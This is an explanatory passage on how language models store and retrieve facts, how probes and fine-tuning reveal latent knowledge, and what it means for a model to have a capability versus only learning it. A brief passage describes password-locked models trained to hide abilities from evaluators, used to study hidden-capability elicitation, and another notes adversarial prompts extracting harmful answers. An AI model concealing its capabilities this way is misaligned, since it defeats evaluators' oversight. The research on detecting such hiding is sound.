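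Large commercial models are trained on many differently worded accounts of most well-known subjects, so nearly everything they store might be extractable. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model, given the source passage up to that fact, could supply it by either completing the sentence or answering a question. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage. Two asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two asked for it in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

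GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of 2025, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. Some of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four questions. If a model passed each question for 92% of facts, and its failures were independent, it would pass all four for only 72%. The actual failures, however, were concentrated in obscure facts and reversed questions, and the models could still pick the right answer to a reversed question from a list about as well as for a direct one. This is good evidence that the models had stored many of the facts they failed to recall.

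When the models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly. This is surprising because the questions need no working out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The advantage of reasoning often persisted or grew when each model had up to 100 attempts at a question, so reasoning did more than slightly raise the probability of answers that were already likely.

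Part of the effect came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. The larger part came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning. The researchers extracted a short list of these facts, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. Writing down related facts probably works somewhat like reciting a biography to reach the fifth sentence, since it recreates some of the context in which the model learned the answer. However, reasoning that contained invented facts was more likely to end in a wrong answer.

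Language models don't necessarily retrieve the facts they store well by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make them better at it. A model may therefore score higher on a factual test after such training without having learned any new facts.

### Ranking the right answer without giving it

Some stored facts seem even harder to reach. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internal activations contain more factual knowledge than its output probabilities reveal. They considered all plausible answers to a question, paired each correct answer with each incorrect one, and defined the model's knowledge, K, as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The scores can come from either the outputs or the internal activations, so the same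 model can have a different K for each.

One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two of the answers were correct and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them put the correct answer first in three of the eight pairs. The researchers then showed the model each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and ranked the answers by the probability of the reply "True", which got five pairs right. A linear probe on the model's activations, trained on other questions, ranked all eight correctly.

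Across three models and about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% if it includes only questions where the model never gave a correct answer in any wording.

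These facts are stored in a fairly weak sense. The probe can recognise a correct answer but can't propose one, and in the extreme cases the researchers had to add the correct answer to the list. When they used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. With the missing correct answers added, it reached 32.0%. Calderon and colleagues are more optimistic, suggesting that a suitable prompt or context might bring out some of the knowledge that appears to exist only in the activations.

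Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a case in which knowledge that seemed hidden mostly was not. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time, so it scored 50%. A probe on its activations scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, so the model appeared to have a lot of knowledge that its answers didn't show.

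The researchers then looked at the last step before the answer, where the model computes one score for "yes" and another for "no". The difference between the two scores ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones 89% of the time, without a probe. The model always answered "yes" because the "yes" score was always higher, but the gap was usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers fitted this threshold, a single number, on other logical structures. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, largely by removing the bias towards "yes". In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe was only about one percentage point better at ranking than the output scores.

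This is a good reason not to treat every successful probe as a discovery of hidden knowledge, but it doesn't account for the results of *Inside-Out*. A bias towards "yes" raises the score of every candidate answer and leaves their order mostly intact, and K depends only on the order. Gekhman and colleagues had already compared their probe with the model's probability of replying "True", which is close to the measure that Villuri and colleagues recommend. That probability was the best output-based score in every setting, and it is much of the reason Llama's gap was small. The two studies also tested different things, since checking a logical conclusion doesn't require a model to recall a fact such as the name of a bus manufacturer. So output probabilities can reveal much of what a model's chosen answer doesn't show, but for some facts in models of this size, the activations seem to hold more.

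### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

All of this concerns facts that were already in the weights before the final round of training. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the fine-tuning examples contain new facts. They first tested a base model, Google's PaLM 2-S, on each question 170 times, using ten few-shot prompts. Some attempts were at temperature zero, where the model gives its most probable answer, and the rest were at a higher temperature, where it samples. They called a fact "highly known" if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, "maybe known" if it was right with only some, "weakly known" if only sampling produced the right answer, and "unknown" if no attempt did.

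They then fine-tuned the model on each category separately and tested it on other facts. The table gives the model's accuracy at the best point in training, usually after five to ten passes over the data, and after 50 passes.

| Facts in the fine-tuning data | Stopped at the best point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
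| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. At the best stopping point it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to test accuracy. Accuracy fell later, as the model learned more of them. It was roughly 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u, where k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same share for unknown examples. When trained on unknown facts alone, the model answered 96% of questions about highly known facts correctly at the best stopping point, but only 56% after 50 passes through the data.

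Gekhman and colleagues took the slow learning as evidence that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining. They also argued that fine-tuning teaches more than style or format, because the choice of examples affected how well the model used knowledge it already had. Training on "maybe known" facts worked better than training on the facts the model knew best, mainly because the model became better at answering other "maybe known" questions.

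Given the findings of *Inside-Out*, a fact labelled "unknown" might still be stored in the model, even if it never appears in 170 attempts. If so, fine-tuning did little to bring such facts out, since no version of the fine-tuned model answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

Later work has confirmed the damage and shown how to avoid much of it. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced the effect with open-ended instructions instead of short factual questions. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced it on newer models, then separated learning the format from learning the facts. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, updating either all the weights or only some. A transformer's attention layers move information between positions in the text, while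 its feed-forward layers process each position separately and are thought to hold much of its factual knowledge.

| What training updated | Known facts in the training data | New facts in the training data | Known facts kept out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 99% | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 100% | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 95% | 1% | 93% |

When training updated only the attention layers, the model learned how to answer the questions but learned almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all its old ones. This is unusually direct evidence that fine-tuning can teach a format without adding knowledge. It also shows that the same examples can teach both the format and the facts when training updates the feed-forward layers.

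The researchers also found a way to add the new facts while avoiding most of the damage. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. They then trained the model on everything, with a penalty for output probabilities that differed from the copy's. Accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. The 2024 result therefore reflects the usual training method more than a fixed limit on fine-tuning.

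Kaplan and colleagues found that the damage was much greater when the new facts were about names that resembled real ones. They invented up to a million places and assigned each to a country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers. The model learned both sets completely, but its score on facts about real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names and by at most 4 with random identifiers. This counts against the explanation they were testing, that a model rewarded for giving answers it has no basis for learns to guess in general, because both sets rewarded such answers equally.

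They explain this by treating the weights as a memory in which each subject has a vector called its key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. A random identifier's key overlaps much less with that of any real city. Names with one or two pieces replaced by random characters did an intermediate amount of damage, which fits this explanation. The result doesn't completely rule out the older explanation, because a model that learned to guess only about things resembling cities would produce a similar pattern. But it is evidence against the idea that the model had run out of room, since a million random identifiers took up room too.

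The 95% for new facts in the table comes from the same questions that the model trained on, so it shows that the weights store the answers, but not that the model could answer differently worded questions. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model could answer almost every question it had trained on and still fail to use most of what it had memorised from the biographies. Anyone who adds facts by fine-tuning should test them with new wordings and with questions that run in the opposite direction.

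## What it means for a model to have a capability

In the invented arithmetic example, fine-tuning raises a model's score from 5 to 70. Whether it gave the model a new capability or brought out one the model already had depends partly on what it means to have a capability. The scores measure only performance, which is what the model did on one occasion under one set of conditions. A capability is what the model can do, whether or not it does it. A propensity is what it tends to do, and learnability is what it could be trained to do.

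### Learning grammar and using it

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle separates three senses in which someone is a "knower". A person who has never studied grammar is a knower only in the sense that human beings can learn it. Someone who has studied it is a knower even while thinking about something else, because they can use the knowledge at will if nothing outside prevents it. Someone looking at a letter A and recognising it is a knower in the fullest sense. For a language model, these senses correspond roughly to learnability, capability and performance.

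Aristotle writes that instruction alters the learner, but that whatever leads a person from having knowledge to using it "ought not to be called teaching but something else". His distinction is close to the modern one between teaching a model and eliciting what it can already do. But fine-tuning doesn't fit the distinction neatly, because it alters the weights even when it only gets a model to use what it already had. It is also unclear what using knowledge "at will" would mean for a language model.

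A model can also fail because of its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, imagine a system that prefers red things to blue ones and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a much stronger preference does. The system may be able to compare the numbers correctly in both cases.

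They express the difference between a capability and a propensity mathematically. For a capability, they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a sets how steeply success rises with ability, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). More ability never lowers this probability. For a propensity, they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)), and rescale the result to peak at 1. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. In their tests on six families of language models, propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than either alone.

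### What counts as trying

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the old idea that people can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. In their version, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across a range of relevant questions when it "tries". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later adopted this definition.

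Harding and Sharadin count a language model's output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it is directed at that task. They don't claim that the model tries in the way a person does. They propose a behavioural test, in which the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to the task and otherwise stay the same.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. If the prompt tells the model to answer 57 whatever the question, the answer is still correct, but the model would also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it isn't trying to add. A model can also try to add and fail, for example by consistently answering one too many, giving 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34.

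To test for a capability, an evaluator asks many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and checks how often the rest are right. Discarding outputs can make a model look more capable than it is. If it attempts only 5 of 100 problems and gets all 5 right, those may have been the easiest 5. Harding and Sharadin therefore advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that the behavioural test doesn't suit every task. In translation, for example, almost any change to the input matters, so evaluators may have to look inside the network instead.

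### Which conditions, and how reliably

Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the method of sampling answers and any filter on the output. To have a capability, the model needs to succeed under only some of these conditions, just as a person who can spot forged vases keeps that ability in a badly lit room. They also require the model to try, to rule out cheating. If the prompt contains the answer, the model can get the question right by repeating it, without trying to solve the problem.

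Harding and Sharadin suggest that few-shot examples work partly by getting the model to try the intended task instead of something else, whereas asking for written steps makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. A base model that immediately guesses an answer may therefore be trying the task and failing. If it reliably solves the same problems when asked to write out the steps, it has the capability.

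They give no general figure for how reliable a model has to be, and other researchers use different thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) counts a question as within a model's capability if the chance of a correct answer on one attempt exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats success as practically impossible below about 2.3%, which is roughly the highest success rate consistent, at 95% confidence, with 128 straight failures. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time is therefore capable of solving it by the first definition but not by the second.

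A low threshold also gives credit for guessing, since a model that picks at random is right 25% of the time on four-option questions. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and chooses every token at random. It could produce any text by luck, but it is able to do hardly anything.

An average score doesn't distinguish unreliability from inability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two models that attempt each of ten tasks four times. The first solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. The second solves nine tasks at least once, but none on all four attempts. Both could score 60% on average, though extra attempts would help only the second.

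### Masks, and agents who cannot try

Simple conditional analyses of human ability have well-known counterexamples. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) describes someone who can do a handstand but would fail on a rocking boat, which masks the ability without removing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) has a similar case, in which a good golfer tries to sink an easy putt and misses.

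A common reply separates general abilities from specific ones. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve right now. Jaster has proposed that an ability requires success in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which someone intends to act, so a golfer who misses one putt can still have the ability to putt. Harding and Sharadin can use both replies because they ask only for reliable success under some conditions. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model would keep its general ability to produce such outputs, although the filtered product could not produce them.

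Agents who cannot try are a harder case for the analysis. In an example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a man has a pathological aversion to red sweets and can't bring himself to choose one. The analysis implies that he can take one, because he would succeed if he chose to. Vetter and Jaster discuss a woman in a coma, who would raise her arm if she tried, because she would have to be awake to try.

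Harding and Sharadin apply this objection to a hypothetical model trained so effectively that it would never try to produce hate speech, whatever the prompt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, even though it seems natural to say that training removed the ability.

Philosophers have suggested several repairs:

- **Deny the disposition.** Fara argues that nothing is disposed to act in a certain way under conditions it cannot be in, so the woman in the coma has no disposition to raise her arm when she tries. Vetter and Jaster, following Clarke, object that salt sealed in an unbreakable container is still soluble.
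- **Require trying to be a close possibility.** This is Peacocke's proposal. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the aversion might be a passing mood. The man could then easily have been willing to take a sweet, but right now he can't.
- **Require an available action.** Mandelkern and colleagues say that a person can do something if there is some action practically available to them such that, if they tried it, they would do the thing.

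Harding and Sharadin are willing to require that an action be available. For a language model, they measure availability by the total probability of the outputs that would count as performing the action. This is more precise than any measure we have for people, but it makes capability depend partly on propensity, because the probability of an attempt is the model's tendency to try. It also needs another threshold, for how high that probability must be before the action counts as available.

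Another reply, from Vihvelin, is that "can" has more than one meaning. The woman in the coma can raise her arm in one sense if the mechanism for raising it is intact, but in another sense she can't, because she is unable to start the movement. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar view, that a model can add if it contains any circuit that performs addition, even if that circuit is never active. Vetter and Jaster think an intact mechanism isn't enough for ability in one important sense. But the intact mechanism may matter more to a safety evaluator who wants an upper limit on what a model could do, since someone else could retrain the model to use it.

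### Five cases

On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a base model that answers questions only after a suitable prompt still has the capability, because the prompt is a background condition. The way a researcher reads the answer is also a background condition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a base model may be unable to answer in the format required by a false-belief test, which asks about another person's mistaken belief, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. Similarly, the small model that answered "yes" to every logic question needed only a different threshold for "yes", so it already had at least a moderate ability to check conclusions.

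However, Harding and Sharadin set no limit on how much a prompt may supply. A prompt could contain a grammar and dictionary of an invented language. A model that used them to translate would really be translating, so the requirement that the model try doesn't exclude this case. Taken literally, their analysis implies that the model could translate the language before anyone had invented it.

If a model performs a task only after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the tuned model has the capability. Whether the base model had it depends on whether some prompt would have worked as well, which we can't tell from the number of examples. The conclusion can even depend on how a developer uses the examples. If the model succeeds with them in a long prompt, the base model has the capability, whereas success after training on them shows only that the tuned model, which has different weights, has it.

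An untrained network has random weights, so no ordinary prompt will get it to add reliably. It can learn to add, just as someone who has never studied grammar can learn grammar. If being able to learn a task counted as having the capability, all untrained networks with the same architecture would have every capability that training could give them, and nobody would learn anything by testing them. Yet Harding and Sharadin see no difference in kind between fine-tuning and training from scratch, since both adjust weights from some starting point. This makes it hard to say exactly how much training a model can need and still count as having a capability, rather than only being able to learn it.

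Whether a model with a calculator can multiply depends on what counts as part of the model. If the calculator is a background condition, a model that gets products right by using one can multiply. But Harding and Sharadin also say that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model if every evaluation holds it fixed, and that very complex software around a model may create a new model. It is clearer to say that the combination can multiply and that the model can use a calculator. An evaluator could check whether the calculator is doing the multiplication by making it return a wrong product and seeing whether the model repeats the error.

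*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies models that handle images as well as text, and proposes measures that separate these contributions. "Natural capability" is the model's success rate without help, and "intrinsic capability" is its success rate when researchers supply correct answers to the steps that a task depends on. The researchers also measure what happens when those answers are wrong. In the bakery problem, supplying the correct costs of the donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes would test whether the model can combine them, even if it can't multiply.

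A model that answers correctly only after a password also has the capability. The password carries no information about the subject, so the model must be supplying the answers. Researchers deliberately train such models to test whether fine-tuning can expose hidden abilities. Without the password, such a model's output may be identical to that of a model that lacks the capability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about latent capabilities in general. An evaluator who can't find the right prompt therefore needs other evidence, commonly how little training the model needs before it succeeds.

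### The argument from little training

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Before fine-tuning, the model failed at a task.
2. After a little fine-tuning, it reliably succeeded.
3. A little fine-tuning cannot create a capability.
4. Therefore, the model had the capability before fine-tuning.

An experiment can show that a model fails at a task and then succeeds after a little fine-tuning, given some measure of "a little", such as the number of examples or the amount of computation or information. The premise that a little fine-tuning cannot create a capability is harder to establish. It probably appeals to people because of the reverse claim, that a little fine-tuning can bring out latent capabilities. Donoway and colleagues say that a latent capability may need only minimal data, but a capability that a model picks up from minimal data was not necessarily latent.

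A model can learn a fact from a single example even when the fact wasn't in its weights beforehand. Suppose someone chooses a first name and a surname at random, each from a list of 1,000, and declares that Odo Farrant keeps the lighthouse in the imaginary town of Quillmere. A base model trained before then can't reliably name the keeper, because a million names are equally likely. After a few training steps on that question and its answer, it can. Picking one name out of a million takes only about 20 bits of information (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20), which easily fits in one example.

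Research on memorisation gives this thought experiment empirical support. *FastMem* (2024) describes training only a model's last feed-forward module to memorise a single passage. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reproduced the effects of fine-tuning on facts about new people in a simple artificial memory, which is evidence that such training mostly alters the associations stored in feed-forward layers. It is still worth testing the base model first, because base models can already reproduce some fine-tuning texts word for word, as *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) points out. Choosing the keeper's name at random makes that very unlikely here.

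The same problem arises when a model learns a rule, so a defender of the argument can't avoid it by replying that knowing one fact isn't a capability and that the model could already understand questions and recall names. Let a ◊ b mean 3a + 2b. A few worked examples might teach a model to compute 4 ◊ 1 = 14 and any number of similar sums. The base model could already multiply and add, so the training supplied only the meaning of the new symbol, which the model had no way to work out beforehand.

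The argument works in some cases. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) analyses a small transformer whose feed-forward layer is built to store a collection of facts and stays fixed during fine-tuning. The model has to infer a relation from examples in the prompt, as someone might infer "capital city" from "France, Paris", and then recall the matching fact about a new subject. In experiments, 8 training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. Fine-tuning couldn't have written the facts into a frozen layer, so they must have been there already, although the model still had to learn how to find the right one.

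### The tuned network is a different model

Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned model as a different model, so its success isn't directly a fact about the base model. Taken strictly, this objection would rule out too many inferences. Developers often round a model's weights to save memory, which also produces a different model, but they can still learn a good deal about the original by testing the rounded version. The inference from one model to the other fails only if the change to the weights might itself have supplied the capability.

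Harding and Sharadin don't treat the difference as a complete barrier either. They argue, for instance, that training on human preferences usually makes a model less likely to attempt harmful tasks but no less able to succeed at them. They think so partly because this training changes the weights relatively little and further fine-tuning easily undoes it. Adversarial prompts can also still get harmful answers from the tuned model, and this is their best evidence because prompting doesn't change the model's weights.

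They also suggest that learning a task with very little computation, compared with the original training, is indirect evidence that a model already had the ability. The Quillmere example shows why computation isn't enough as a measure, since a few training steps take almost no computation and can still add a fact that the base model didn't have.

### Premises that would make it sound

The argument becomes much stronger if it concerns what the training supplied instead of how much training there was:

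1. The tuned model succeeds on new cases, and it does so by using certain knowledge or a certain method.
2. The fine-tuning examples neither contained that knowledge or method nor gave the model enough to work it out.
3. Anything the tuned model uses that didn't come from fine-tuning was already in the base model.
4. Therefore, the base model had the knowledge or method.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 50 pairs of English and Swahili sentences, which contain a few hundred different Swahili words. The model can then translate newspaper articles that use thousands. The 50 pairs can't have supplied most of that vocabulary, so the base model must already have had it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the lighthouse example, because the single training example contained the keeper's name.

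A control experiment can test whether the examples were enough. The developer could fine-tune a similar model, pretrained without Swahili, on the same 50 pairs. If this model translated the articles equally well, the original model's success would be no evidence that it already knew Swahili. If it failed, pretraining on Swahili must have contributed something, though perhaps only a head start in learning the task rather than the whole ability. For example, a model that already plays chess might learn a variant from a few examples that would be useless to a beginner.

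The developer can still conclude only that the base model had the vocabulary. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the developer must also show that under some background conditions the base model would reliably have succeeded when it tried, before saying that it could translate. The most direct way to show this is to find a prompt that works, and then the developer no longer needs fine-tuning as evidence. If no prompt works, anyone who equates capabilities with internal circuits could still say that the base model was able to translate, provided it contained the whole mechanism. Harding and Sharadin's analysis would instead imply that the base model had much of what translation requires, but that only the tuned model could translate.

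## The difference between elicitation and teaching

Training elicits a capability when it brings out something the model could already do, and teaches one when it adds something the model lacked. Some authors call teaching "capability creation". One round of training can do both. In the Swahili example, the 50 sentence pairs drew on vocabulary the base model already had, but they may also have taught it how to translate.

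### Why the training method doesn't settle it

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each teach a model something new or elicit what it can already do. People often assume that only reinforcement learning teaches, because it explores while supervised fine-tuning imitates its examples. But one supervised example can teach a model that Odo Farrant keeps the lighthouse at Quillmere. A developer could teach the same fact with rewards alone, by letting the model guess and rewarding the right name, although with a million equally likely names the first success would take about a million guesses on average. Either method can also change only the format of a model's answers. If a grader reads only the number after four hash signs, then training on examples that contain hash signs and rewarding answers the grader can read will both make hash signs more common.

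In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu argue that supervised training raises the probability of whatever examples the developers choose. Those examples can come from people, a stronger model, a search program or the model's own successful attempts. Training a model on its own successes mostly makes it more reliable, whereas examples from a search program may contain methods the model would not have found. Rewards can only reinforce what the model produces during training, and the usual penalty for drifting keeps the model near its starting point.

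Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, show how much the results of fine-tuning depend on the examples. They trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by a larger reasoning model, and its score on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. When they used the same problems and final write-ups without the exploratory reasoning, the score reached only 17.0%. In a separate comparison with the same problems and number of updates, supervised training beat reinforcement learning on all five reasoning tests, though the two runs used different amounts of computation. *Beyond Compression* (2026) and *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also report that supervised training let models solve problems they had missed before training, even with very many attempts.

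### What a model can reach

Li and Liu propose asking which behaviours the base model could already reach. In probability theory, the support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. A natural test would be to count training as elicitation if the behaviour is in the base model's support, and as teaching if it is not.

That test is too weak, because the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities never gives any token a probability of zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Harding and Sharadin's random model UNIFORM would produce any particular 20-token answer with a probability of about 1 in 10⁹⁴. Every short correct answer is therefore already in its support, so by the strict test no training could count as teaching it one.

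Li and Liu therefore use "accessible support", the set of behaviours a model can produce in practice within a finite budget of samples and computation. Elicitation makes behaviours within this set more likely, and teaching extends the set. They divide post-training into four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The base model already behaves in the desired way under ordinary sampling, and the examples cover that behaviour well. Training makes it steadier. Much training in format and style belongs here.
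- **Tail reweighting.** The base model rarely succeeds, but successes turn up over many attempts. Training that selects them can produce a large gain on a benchmark without adding a new behaviour.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success depends on a run of unlikely intermediate steps, so ordinary sampling almost never gets to the end. Training needs help from search, tools or rewards for partial progress.
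- **Unsupported.** Neither the examples nor the model's attempts contain the behaviour, so there is nothing to copy or reward. The model needs new data, more pretraining or a different design.

Suppose a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, independently of the others. It will produce a complete solution about once in ten billion attempts. But if a program can check each step and keep the correct ones, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Training on the resulting solution could make the model reliable at a task that ordinary sampling would almost never complete.

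Li and Liu would count this as discovery, but the same search would have solved the problem without any training. Their list of budgets includes search, so the solution was arguably already within the base model's accessible support. The list also includes optimisation, which could cover fine-tuning itself and leave very little to count as teaching. They say that accessible support is a diagnostic idea with no single correct way to measure it, so anyone who claims that training extended it needs to specify what help the base model was allowed.

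### The reweighting rule

The difference between a rare behaviour and an unreachable one can be made more precise for reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift. Let p(y) be the base model's probability of giving response y to some question, q(y) the probability after training, and R(y) the reward. Training looks for the q that maximises

Σ q(y)R(y) − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q has moved from p, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

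At the best q, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. Adding a little probability to response y changes the total at a rate of R(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y)) − β, so this quantity must be the same for every response. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

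Now suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, with β = 0.2. The weights of correct answers are multiplied by exp(5), or about 148, and those of wrong answers by 1. If the base model was right 1% of the time, correct answers get a total weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48 against 0.99 for wrong ones, so the trained model is right about 60% of the time. If the base model was right one time in a million, the same reward makes the trained model right only about 0.015% of the time.

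Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the rule as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the tuned model as the posterior. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their relative frequencies. If the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, which in practice tends to make a model's text repetitive and less fluent.

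With β = 0.07, the rule would in principle raise the probability of the one-in-a-million answer to about 62%. But the training program has to find the answer before it can reward it. If it samples 16 responses to the problem on each of 100 passes, it has about a 0.16% chance of seeing even one correct answer. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from getting the model to match it, and here the second task fails.

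Li and Liu extend the rule to supervised fine-tuning by finding the reward that would turn the base model's distribution into that of the examples. This reward is β log(p_demo(y)/p(y)), where p_demo(y) is the frequency of y in the examples. It grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero, and they place the boundary between elicitation and teaching where it becomes infinite. But a language model's probabilities never reach zero, so its fine-tuned version is always a reweighting of the base model under some reward. Calling a change "reweighting" therefore doesn't show that it was elicitation. Raising an answer from one in a million to an even chance multiplies its odds by a million, and whether that counts as bringing out an existing behaviour again depends on the budget.

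### Dividing the gain from 5 to 70

Suppose a developer applies this to the invented arithmetic test, on which fine-tuning raised the score from 5 problems to 70. A lenient grader, which accepts a correct answer in any format, finds 30 correct answers in the base model's original outputs. Given 64 tries at each problem, the base model solves 62 of the problems at least once. The tuned model solves 70 on a single try with either grader.

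| Part of the gain | Problems | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 30 | 25 | The original grader could not read the answers |
| From 30 to 62 | 32 | The base model could reach the answer, but not reliably |
| From 62 to 70 | 8 | The base model did not reach the answer in 64 tries |

The table assumes that the sets are nested, meaning that each larger set of solved problems contains all the smaller ones. So it assumes that the tuned model solves all 62 problems that the base model solved at least once. If the tuned model had lost six of them, it would have solved 14 problems that the base model never did, instead of 8. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found that post-training on agent tasks pushes each task towards being always or never solved, so a tuned model may well lose problems that its base model sometimes got right.

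The split between 25 and 32 also depends on the order of the steps. If the developer had sampled 64 answers before switching graders, more of the credit would probably have gone to repeated tries and less to lenient grading. The order would not change the remaining 8.

However, the count of eight unsolved problems depends on the number of tries. If the base model solves a problem on 1% of tries, the chance that it fails all 64 is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. With fifteen such problems, it would leave eight unsolved on average, which could account for the full count. With 640 tries, the chance of missing each problem falls to about 0.2%. At 95% confidence, 64 failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%. In the reweighting example, training raised a success rate of 1% to 60%, so some of the eight problems may have needed only reweighting.

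The model may also have solved some of the 32 problems by guessing. If the answers are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a model that guesses at random has about a 47% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 64 tries.

### Twenty-nine reasoning traces

Another approach is to give the same small set of examples to different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had already been through some post-training, on as few as 29 traces of written-out reasoning from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1. The 32-billion-parameter version recovered substantial reasoning performance. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved slightly or got worse, even though they became better at predicting the text of unseen traces.

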